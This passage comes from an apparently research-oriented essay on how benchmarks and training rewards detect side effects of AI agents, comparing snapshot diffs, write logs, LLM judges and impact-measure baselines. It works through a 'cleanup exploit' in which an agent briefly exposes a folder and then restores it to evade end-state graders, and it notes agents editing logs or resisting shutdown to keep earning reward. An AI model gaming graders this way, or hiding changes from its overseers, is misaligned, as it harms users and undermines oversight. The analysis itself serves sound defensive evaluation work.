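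A counter used as a penalty subtracts one unit for each row changed, regardless of the direction of the change. It doesn't record values, so it can't distinguish opening and closing a folder from renaming it twice. It also needs a reference run for comparison. If the reference solution used one write, an agent that did the task correctly in two would appear to have made an extra one. An unneeded write can also hide a missing one in the same table, since the total stays the same. These problems didn't arise for Abrich, whose duplicate runs differed from the correct ones by a single repeated call, but agents in training would take many different routes.

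An *append-only log*, where the environment can add entries but nobody can delete them, solves most of these problems. If each entry records the time, the object, the old value and the new value, the grader can detect that the folder was public and for how long. It can then penalize exposing a folder more than renaming one.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 300 tasks with logs of this general kind. Its simulated services, such as a mail server or a customer database, run outside the agent's sandbox and record every request from the moment they start. This separation matters because a log is useless if the agent can edit it. The ServiceNow agents that created scripts with all the privileges of their login might have been able to edit the log if those privileges covered it.

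An ordinary snapshot often contains a trace of a restored change too. When the agent closes the folder, the database usually updates the folder's last-modified timestamp. Graders such as Agent-Diff's ignore this field, but a designer could look for records in which only the timestamp has changed. The agent wrote to these records but left their contents as they were at the start, which happens in a cleanup exploit and also when an agent saves a form without editing it. This method can't detect a record that the agent created and then deleted, because no row remains in the final snapshot.

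### Scoring each database operation

*Copy-on-Write Scoring* (Roy and Hölzel, 2026) describes software that records an agent's writes inside a real application. The software splits each database table into a base table, which holds the real data, and a changes table, which holds whatever the agent writes. The agent works with a merged view of both, so it seems to be editing the real data but never changes it. Each entry in the changes table records the session, the operation, the time and whether the agent deleted the row.

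The score compares the rows that the agent wrote with the rows in a reference session:

structural score = matched / (matched + missing + extra)

Matched rows occur in both sessions, missing rows only in the reference, and extra rows only in the agent's session. If the agent wrote to a row several times, only the last version counts. Roy and Hölzel therefore describe the score as independent of the agent's path.

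That doesn't seem quite right for a restored row. Once the agent writes to a row, the row is in the changes table, even if its final version is identical to the original. By the matching rule, a folder opened and then closed should therefore count as an extra row, just like a folder left open. Suppose the reference session writes only one row, the colleague's copy of the report. The careful agent then scores 1 out of 1, and the agent that opened the folder scores 1 out of 2, whether or not it closes the folder again.

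The software has an option that changes this for some exploits. It removes records that the agent created and later deleted, so that the score reflects only the agent's "net intent". Suppose that the agent exposes the folder by creating a public link, which has its own row in the database, and deletes the link afterwards. The scores should then be:

| Route | Option off | Option on |
| --- | --- | --- |
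| Careful route | 1 | 1 |
| Folder setting changed to public and back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Public link created and deleted | 0.5 | 1 |

The option is convenient in applications where agents create many harmless temporary records, but it also restores the full score to an agent that used a temporary record to do something dangerous.

Roy and Hölzel also score individual operations by how much each one changes the structural score. These step scores are meant to show where a run went wrong, but in the folder example they point to the wrong step. The structural score starts at 0 because the colleague's copy is missing. It stays at 0 when the agent opens the folder, rises to 0.5 with the import, and doesn't change when the agent closes the folder. Opening and closing the folder therefore each score 0, while the import scores 0.5 instead of 1, so someone looking for the faulty step would probably suspect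 the import.

These scores could also serve as training rewards for each step, as Roy and Hölzel suggest. But, like signed charges, their sum telescopes to the score for the whole session. Rewarding each operation would help the agent learn which ones were useful, but it wouldn't add a penalty for anything the session score leaves out.

Roy and Hölzel had five models carry out 20 workflows in Plane, an open-source project management program. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 47 extra rows in one workflow and 44 in another by changing labels and assigning people beyond what was requested. These were again unrequested changes in general, not offsetting or cleanup in particular. Roy and Hölzel's software currently works with PostgreSQL databases, and they leave complicated triggers, where one write automatically sets off others, for future work.

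### Milestones, forbidden events and exact counts

ToolSandbox, a set of simulated phone apps, uses milestones, which are events that should happen at some point in a successful run. A designer can also specify events that must never happen during the run. If the designer forbids public folders, the agent fails as soon as it opens one, even if it closes it later. This method suits actions that are known in advance to be dangerous and, unlike SABENCH, doesn't require a list of every permitted write.

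However, such a check covers only the events someone thought of. Abrich describes a separate 2026 study that took correct final states from three benchmarks, including ToolSandbox, altered them in harmful ways, and reran the benchmarks' graders. The graders rejected 100 of the 110 altered states. All ten misses were unrequested changes in ToolSandbox. A grader that looks for particular events would probably miss such changes, though Abrich doesn't give the cause. The altered states still contained the damage, so the study didn't test changes that were later undone either.

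*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the environment to 511 tools and to tasks that involve images. Its state check tests whether the differences between the initial and final snapshots match the changes the task should produce, so it would miss a folder that the agent exposed and then closed again. A language model also assesses the whole trajectory, and detecting the exposure would depend on that assessment.

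The benchmark in *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Its 656 cases test whether agents gather enough evidence before taking a consequential action, such as issuing a refund. In 175 of them, the agent should investigate and then change nothing. Any consequential action fails the case, even if the agent later reverses it.

In another 131 cases, the agent must take exactly one correct action, after which the episode ends, so offsetting is impossible. The program checks all this by replaying the agent's tool calls, without a language model. Of the ten combinations of model and agent software tested, the best passed 67.2% of all cases. Failures often came from investigating too little or acting too early, so this result is weak evidence about side effects.

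Exact counts work best when the task has only one correct action. In a longer task, an agent that makes a mistake and uses another call to correct it would fail a strict count.

### Language models that read the whole run

The transcript includes the calls that open and close the folder, so a language model reading it could detect the exposure. The model could also assess whether anyone was likely to find the folder in those few seconds, which is hard to write into a fixed rule. But in practice, models have missed many simpler problems.

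Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash complete transcripts, including every tool call, and the source code of their grader. They withheld only the services' logs and the final snapshots. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader had found, and 15 of 118 cases in which the agent handled errors badly. The grader detects safety violations by applying fixed rules to the contents of tool calls. Since the transcripts included those calls, the model seems to have had the evidence it needed but to have applied the rules unreliably. Ye and colleagues report that it sometimes rationalized the agent's actions.

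Twenty-seven violations is a small sample, and Gemini 3 Flash is a small model by current standards. The comparison also treats the fixed rules as correct, so it can't reveal violations that both methods missed. But the comparison is still a good reason to use code for anything that a rule can express exactly. If making a folder public is against the rules, a program can search the log for that call without interpreting it.

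*AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long computer tasks, using eleven models and five kinds of agent software. The best judge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good runs and on bad runs) of 80.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting judges use tools didn't consistently help. GPT-5.5 did better when it could investigate the run with a command-line program, but Qwen 3.6 27B did better when it received the run in its prompt.

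The judges had particular trouble with side effects. GPT-5.5 was the best at recognizing them, but Abrich reports that it correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of the 232 runs labelled as having bad side effects. The benchmark produces its bad runs by pairing a recorded run with the instructions for a related task, so these side effects are changes that would have been right for a different request. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well judges detect changes that an agent later undoes. A judge might also have correctly rejected some of the runs but given the wrong reason.

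Restored changes are probably harder to spot, especially for a judge that inspects the final state with its tools and finds nothing wrong. A program could search the write log for fields that changed but ended with their original value. The language model would then only have to judge whether each change could have done harm.

### Several actions in one step

In BrowserGym, a step can contain several actions, and the grader runs only after all of them. An agent that fills in an extra field and submits the form within one step is graded once, after the page and its flag are gone. AgentLab, a companion library, includes settings that allow only one action per step, which is the case Abrich's experiment covers. Agents in MM-ToolSandBox can write Python code with loops and many tool calls, so the whole folder exploit could fit into one block of code.

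A check after every step depends on how much the agent does in each step, which the agent can often choose. Logs kept by the services or the database don't have this problem, since they can record every request or write within a step. SABENCH uses the agent's tool calls, which is enough as long as every write goes through a tool.

### Reads and outside messages

Both SABENCH and Roy and Hölzel's software score only writes. But an agent can do harm without changing any record, for example by opening a confidential file it doesn't need. The harm in the folder example also comes from a read, when the stranger downloads the salary list.

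*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks what an agent searched for, fetched, cited and had permission to access. In one case study, two language models scored an agent's plausible answer 0.85 or higher, but GroundEval scored it 0 because the log showed that the agent had never retrieved the document on which the answer depended. The same kind of log can also show that an agent read something it was forbidden to access.

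Outgoing messages are easier to detect if they go through a simulated service. SABENCH's email tools are part of its environment, so a sent email appears as a write visible outside the workspace. An agent with real internet access could send data to a server outside the environment. None of the simulated tables would change, so the designer would need a record of network traffic to detect the transfer.

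### The cost of checking

The simplest way to check each step is to copy the whole database after it, but this is slow unless the database is small. *BranchBench* (2026) points out that full copies duplicate the data they have in common, so they quickly become impractical. Copy-on-write methods such as Roy and Hölzel's store only the rows that change.

A designer can also save time by checking only after writes. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that 14–18% of agents' steps on τ-bench changed the environment. At that rate, a 50-step episode would need 7 to 9 checks.

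They also found that writes affected success much more than reads did. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each write above or below the reference solution's count cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each read or other action that changed nothing. This supports concentrating on writes if the aim is to complete tasks, but it is weaker evidence that reads are safe to ignore, because τ-bench grades mainly by the final database, which a read can't change.

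The overhead also depends on how often the agent triggers the check. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the overhead of a different safeguard, which scores a machine-learning agent's work with a protected copy of the grading code. The safeguard added about 2% to the typical running time when the agent changed nothing, but 25–31% when agents worked normally, partly because they ran more evaluations.

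### Checks that disturb the run

Frequent checks can also change the result. Abrich cites *The grader is an intervention*, an anonymous 2026 paper in which more frequent grading turned 17 of 142 published AppWorld successes (12%) into failures. It is unclear from the number alone whether the extra checks found real faults or caused the failures, though the title suggests interference. If a check breaks a correct run, an agent in training loses reward for something the grader did.

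Code on the agent's side can also interfere with the grader. In an earlier version of Abrich's audit, the program that filled in the forms shared a data object with the grader. In nine runs, the program overwrote the serial number the grader expected. The grader then accepted records with the wrong serial number, and Abrich first counted these runs as confirmed errors in WorkArena. Abrich later found the fault by reading the code and withdrew those findings.

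Running the grader in a separate browser session to avoid disturbing the agent doesn't work for WorkArena's forms, because the grader finds the new record through an identifier stored in the session that submitted it. When Abrich called the grader from another session, it reported a failure even though the record was in the database.

SABENCH avoids the problem by replaying the agent's writes after the run, without touching the original environment. A replay is reliable only if the environment behaves the same way each time. For example, WorkArena gives every new hardware form a fresh serial number, which made 27 of Abrich's planned pairs unusable. Logging values at each write during the original run avoids this weakness, so it is the better choice when such differences are expected.

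## Cleanup that users want, and rewards that allow it

If an agent has made a folder public, the user wants it made private again. But a one-sided or unsigned penalty doesn't restore the lost reward when the agent does this, so the agent scores higher by leaving the folder public. This matters because agents make mistakes and some tasks require temporary changes that must be undone.

Victoria Krakovna described this problem in 2020, in her post on baselines (published as Vika) and in her paper with colleagues on future tasks.

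### The open door and the red light

In her first example, an agent has to go to the shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent has a stepwise inaction baseline with inaction rollouts, so the penalty for each action includes its predicted later effects:

1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing more, the vase would break, and if it had left the door shut, the vase would have stayed whole. The agent pays for the vase at this point.
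2. The agent is now outside, and the baseline for its next action starts with the door open. A broken vase has become the default outcome.
3. If the agent walks off, it pays nothing more. If it closes the door, it saves the vase but gets no refund.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the shop, and loses 3 if a vase is broken and 0.1 for the step it takes to close the door.

| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
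| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise, counting losses only | 7 | 6.9 |
| Stepwise, counting losses and gains | 7 | 3.9 |
| Inaction since the start | 7 | 9.9 |

In the middle row, the agent is penalized twice over the vase, once for endangering it and once for saving it. The ordinary inaction baseline is a house where nobody opened the door. The vase is intact there, so the agent avoids the penalty by closing the door.

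In the red-light example, an agent is rewarded for driving a car along a straight road from A to B, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving unless the agent does something. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for a collision when it accelerates, because the rollout from that moment ends in one. At the light, driving on is the default and incurs no penalty, while braking is a deviation and would probably incur one. Vika concludes that this baseline gives the agent an incentive to run the light. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car never left A, so the agent has a reason to brake.

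The penalty fails in both examples because the agent incurs it on every route to the goal. It can discourage the agent from starting, but it has no influence on what the agent does after that.

A rollout that followed the agent's own plan would solve this, since an agent that planned to brake would not be penalized for a collision. But it would also bring back the cleanup exploit, as explained earlier. The penalty would have to distinguish between opening a door the agent had to open and opening a folder it could have left alone.

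### Whether the undone effect was part of the task

Vika argues that whether undoing an effect is good or bad depends on whether the effect was part of the task's objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and nobody wants strangers or wind in the house, so it should close the door. In the conveyor-belt example, keeping the vase off the belt is the objective, so the agent should leave it off. Likewise, a booking agent should release a second room it reserved while comparing prices, but keep the room the user chose.

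A stepwise baseline can't make this distinction because it removes the incentive for all offsetting, including the kind that users want.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their effects, to decide what the agent may reverse. If the task has a definite goal state, the task's consequences are everything the arrows lead to from that state. The agent shouldn't reverse those, but it may reverse anything else. In the booking example, arrows lead from the reservation to the room's availability and the guest's travel plans. No arrow leads from the reservation to the spare room the agent reserved earlier.

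Someone has to supply the graph, though, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem. The rule also stops the agent from undoing unwanted consequences of the goal. For example, if the reservation triggers an email to the whole company, the agent couldn't recall it.

### Allowing the agent to undo things

Krakovna prefers to go back to the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The reward should be *state-based*, like the one for an intact vase, so that the agent receives it only in states where the task is complete. She argues that this is a fair demand on the designer, who has to specify the task anyway but can't list everything the agent should leave alone.

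Krakovna and colleagues tested the inaction baseline together with an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, provided they would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. In four gridworlds, agents that computed this reward exactly caused no side effects and didn't interfere with the sushi. A neural-network approximation did less well, causing 0.53 side effects per episode in a puzzle with two boxes, compared with 2 for an agent without the extra reward. None of these worlds required the agent to undo anything, so the door example remains untested.

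When outcomes depend on chance, the inaction baseline also has to use the same chance events as the actual run. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person from knocking it over, but it also shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. A baseline that averaged over all cases would lose this distinction. A sandbox can reproduce the same chance events by reusing the random seed, but the researchers see no clear way to do this outside a simulation.

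Lindner and colleagues accept that some offsetting is desirable but see problems with a state-based reward. Some tasks have no goal state, and they also worry that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may make the agent ignore side effects that persist after the task is complete. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step with the task complete, and can finish two steps sooner by breaking a second vase. If the broken vase adds a penalty of 0.1 in each of the 15 remaining steps, the agent gains 2 and loses 1.5.

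They also point out that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A grader that gives reward only once, based on the final snapshot of a fixed-length episode, largely avoids both this problem and the incentive to hurry. Many benchmarks already work this way. For agents that run continuously, Lindner and colleagues seem right to call offsetting unsolved.

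### Resetting the baseline

For cases where the designer can't write a state-based reward, Vika suggests the hybrid described earlier, in which the inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. Between rewards, the baseline allows offsetting, so the agent on its way to the shop still has a reason to close the door.

The proposal assumes that rewards are rare and mark real progress on the task. If the designer adds small shaping rewards along the way, each one resets the baseline, and frequent resets make it behave much like the stepwise baseline. The designer also has to run inaction rollouts at each reset and at the end of the episode to catch delayed effects.

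In the folder example, the result depends on when the reward arrives. If it arrives as soon as the colleague has a copy, while the folder is still public, the agent is penalized 0.5 for the open folder at the reset, and the open folder becomes part of the baseline. Closing it is now a deviation that brings another 0.5 penalty, so the agent gets 0.40 for leaving the folder open and −0.15 for closing it. If the reward arrives only after the agent has closed the folder, there is nothing to penalize at the reset, so the exploit earns 0.85 and beats the careful route again.

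### Objections and replies

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the pedestrian example needs some understanding of what the effects mean, since a dead pedestrian is a disaster and a pigeon flying off the road is not. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each one counts. Killing a pedestrian closes off more options than startling a pigeon, so a measure based on options would penalize the killing more.

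Koen Holtman, another commenter, doubted that counting lost options could reproduce people's views on running over humans, cats and pigeons. Krakovna then agreed that impact measures probably can't entirely avoid relying on knowledge of what people value, though an agent might learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world. A database designer faces a smaller version of this problem, because a state diff doesn't show that a changed access permission matters more than a changed label.

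Armstrong also argued that the stepwise penalty is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that an agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot walks towards one button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach another. If the robot can temporarily block its own path to the other button, it incurs one penalty for the block and then walks without further penalty. It gains from this even if it never intended to press the other button.

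This is a weaker argument for changing the baseline than it appears, because Armstrong found the same problem with the inaction and starting-state baselines. He attributed the problem to measures that depend on what the agent is able to do. A state diff depends only on the records, so an agent gains nothing merely by limiting its own options.

A more practical difficulty is that standard reinforcement learning methods assume the *Markov property*, meaning that a reward depends on the current situation and not on the history that led to it. A stepwise baseline needs only the previous state, but the inaction baseline also needs the number of steps since the start, and the hybrid needs the state at the last reset. This hardly matters for a static database, where the inaction baseline is always the starting snapshot. It also matters less when training uses one score for the whole episode, because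 the grader can compute that score from a complete log.

Krakovna suggested restoring the property by charging a single penalty at the start, based on comparing the agent's planned run with one in which it does nothing. When a reader asked how this would help, since the penalty would depend on the agent's whole policy, she proposed picking a random step and comparing the two runs at that step. This requires a full model of the environment, which a sandbox can provide.

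The random check works well on the folder if the grader picks one of the first three steps. The folder is open in two of them when the agent uses the exploit, so the expected penalty is 0.33 and the exploit earns 0.52, which is less than the careful route but more than leaving the folder open. But if the grader picks from 20 steps, the expected penalty falls to 0.05 and the exploit earns 0.80, because the check would usually miss a brief exposure in a long episode.

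### Charging for the mess and for leaving it

A designer with a log of every change can get the same order more reliably by combining two charges. The agent pays 0.5 when it opens the folder and never gets this back. It pays another 0.5 if the folder is still open at the end. The returns are:

- careful route: 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70
- folder opened and closed again: 1 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.35
- folder opened and left open: 1 − 2 × 0.05 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.10

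This is the order a user would want. The opening penalty makes the shortcut unattractive. Once the agent has incurred that penalty, the final penalty still gives it a reason to close the folder, because closing lowers the reward by 0.05 but avoids losing 0.5.

In general, write c for the opening charge and e for the charge on a folder left open. As before, g is the shortcut's gain, 0.20, and k is the cost of restoring, 0.05. The order is right if

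c > g − k and e > k

so here c must exceed 0.15 and e must exceed 0.05. The table shows what happens with other values.

| Opening charge | Final charge | Careful | Opened and closed | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.70 | −1.15 | −3.10 |

With an opening charge of only 0.1, the agent gains from the cleanup exploit. With a final charge of only 0.02, an agent that has opened the folder gets more reward by leaving it open. The final charge also has to be large enough to justify the repair with the highest k that the designer wants. In the earlier variant where the agent has to reset access to five files, k is 0.25. If that repair succeeds only 40% of the time, attempting it reduces a final charge of 0.5 by 0.20 on average, which is less than k.

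The large charges in the last row cause trouble when some tasks can be done only by opening a folder briefly. If the grader doesn't exempt those tasks, the agent earns 0.85 − c for doing one and cleaning up, where c is the opening charge, and 0 for refusing. The charge must therefore lie between 0.15 and 0.85. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers often start with a high penalty and lower it until the agent does its job, which can skip the useful range. A designer who tried 2, then 1, then 0 would go straight from an agent that refuses such tasks to one that opens folders freely.

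The rule also requires giving the agent time to clean up, so the episode can't end at the moment of success, even though ending it there prevents offsetting. The grader must also exempt the changes the user asked for. If it subtracted 0.3 for each of the two records in the hotel booking when the agent changed them, and another 0.3 for each one still changed at the end, the agent would get −0.20 for keeping the booking and 0.35 for cancelling it after the reward. The second penalty is an ordinary end-state penalty, so it restores the incentive to undo the user's booking. As before, an exemption and a success check on the final state remove that incentive.

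Even with good weights, the rule doesn't make the agent hurry, because the reward is the same whether the agent closes the folder immediately or 50 calls later. A small additional penalty for every call made while the folder is open would fix this.

A harder problem arises if the agent opens the folder by mistake. It can close the folder and then take the careful route, which needs eight calls in all and yields 0.10. Or it can use the open folder for the shortcut and close it afterwards, which yields 0.35. The mistake has already lowered its reward in either case, so the agent does better by exploiting it.

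### What people want from a repair

Under the final charge, a repair counts as complete once the folder is private again. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents should behave after causing harm, found that people expect more than that. The researchers generated 775 scenarios, asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices, and drew eight criteria from the explanations. The right-hand column of the table applies these criteria to the folder.

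| Criterion | What it could mean for the public folder |
| --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | Find out whether anyone downloaded the files |
| Focus | Change this folder's access and leave other folders alone |
| Likelihood of success | Use a reliable method and confirm that the link no longer works |
| Speed | Close the folder before doing anything else |
| Long-term resolution | Prevent the same exposure from happening again |
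| Avoiding side harms | Keep access for the people who had it before |
| Communication | Tell the owner what happened |
| Autonomy | Let the owner decide what to do about any leaked files |

A comparison of snapshots can check the folder's permissions and perhaps the access list. It reveals little about the rest.

The researchers then collected 1,130 comparisons of plans from 230 people. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even if these were somewhat less thorough and less effective at long-term prevention. But in scenarios about granting access automatically, which are the closest to the folder example, they gave more weight to communication, long-term resolution and the user's own choice than in other scenarios.

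People often disagreed about which plan was better. For 130 pairs of plans that two people had judged, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, but hasty or confused ratings would also lower kappa, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, it would be difficult to turn "a good repair" into a precise training reward.

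BackBench is a set of 50 tasks for testing agents on a simulated Linux desktop. Each task starts after an agent has done some damage. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public Slack channel. In one recorded repair, an agent deleted the message, checked in both Slack and Google Sheets that only the accounting team had access, posted the file in the right channel and explained the error. If the grader had looked only at the public channel, deleting the message would have been enough to pass.

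Li and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own with two versions that wrote ten recovery plans and had another model choose one. In one version, GPT-4.1 chose the plan using the eight criteria. In the other, a small model trained on the human comparisons chose it. People who watched pairs of complete runs preferred the trained model's version to the plain agent an estimated 67% of the time, and the GPT-4.1 version 61% of the time. The advantage was largest when the agent had 15 steps instead of 50.

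So a modest amount of data on people's preferences can improve repairs. But in these tasks the agent is told that harm has occurred and asked to respond, so they don't show whether an agent would notice a mess and repair it unprompted.

A designer who used such a preference model in training would also need to be cautious about giving a bonus for good repairs. Under the combined rule, the careful route yields 0.35 more than opening and closing the folder. If the bonus were above 0.35, the agent would get the most reward by causing the exposure and then repairing it.

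### Holding changes back until approval

Another way to deal with a mess is to keep the agent's changes out of the real system until they have been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent edits or deletes a file, the change goes into a *shadow state*, a private version that only the agent can see. Outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks all the pending changes together, including which earlier results they were based on. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards everything.

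If the folder's permissions were part of the shadow state, the agent could open the folder and close it again without exposing it to anyone, so an end-of-episode comparison would be adequate for that change. But an agent that learned in training to open folders and close them again could still do harm in a workplace without a shadow state.

Cordon also does much of the cleanup itself, so cleanup depends less on the agent's incentives. Chen and colleagues ran five scripted failures three times each and tested whether work could resume after the software's cleanup. With Cordon, work could resume in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and work couldn't resume in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup allowed work to resume in 12 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions.

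In a separate test of 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of the actions in advance, and Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon is meant to catch and adapted the competing defences themselves. Average task time rose from about 26 to 31 seconds when every request for approval succeeded.

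EffectMatch, the program by Zhang and colleagues, compares an agent's lasting changes with those an application approved, and it can do this before the changes become permanent. In one task, a customer wants to cancel any part of an order that can still be cancelled. The phone has arrived, but its case hasn't shipped. The approved outcome cancels the case, refunds 35 and leaves the phone alone. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the whole result and the order stayed as it was.

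Their experiments also tested a simpler safeguard that discarded a run after any tool error. It rejected 21 of 618 correct runs because the agent had hit an error and recovered from it. EffectMatch checked the pending result instead and kept all 618.

The approach requires someone to work out the correct result in advance. For the 206 tasks behind those 618 runs, the researchers used saved results from correct runs, which an application handling a new request wouldn't have. They derived the approved results independently for 12 of their business tasks. On a PostgreSQL database, EffectMatch locks the tables it is checking until it accepts or rejects the change, so a slow approval could delay other people's work.

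### Effects that cannot be held back

How much EffectMatch can prevent depends on the system that the agent is changing. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three types:

| Type | What EffectMatch can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotable | Inspect the finished change and discard it if it is wrong | A database transaction, or a draft that needs publishing |
| Mediated | Write the request itself from the approved change, send it through the only available channel, and check afterwards | A remote service that recognises repeated requests |
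| Opaque | Restrict the request and check afterwards | An outside service without those controls |

With mediated and opaque systems, the effect happens before the check. In a test on GitHub, the researchers changed an issue's title after a request. EffectMatch detected the mismatch in all 40 trials and stopped later steps from relying on the result, but the wrong title stayed in place. Chen and colleagues describe the same limit for Cordon, which can delay a message but can't recall it once it is sent. Cordon also can't guarantee that it will undo what a tool does outside Cordon's control, so it either blocks the tool or records that the action has left the protected area.

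Some tasks require real actions before the check at the end. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's answer before it can place an order has to send the question first. If the colleague's workspace belongs to another company, the import works only through a real public link, so simulating public access in the shadow state doesn't help. The designer has to approve that access separately or penalize the agent when it opens it.

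Approval can also delay a repair. Zhang and colleagues treat any later correction as a new change that needs its own approval, so an agent can't make further unapproved changes in the name of cleaning up. But while the agent waits for permission to close an exposed folder, strangers can still download the files. A designer could approve a few narrow repairs in advance, such as restoring a folder's previous access list. The agent would have to save that list before changing it.
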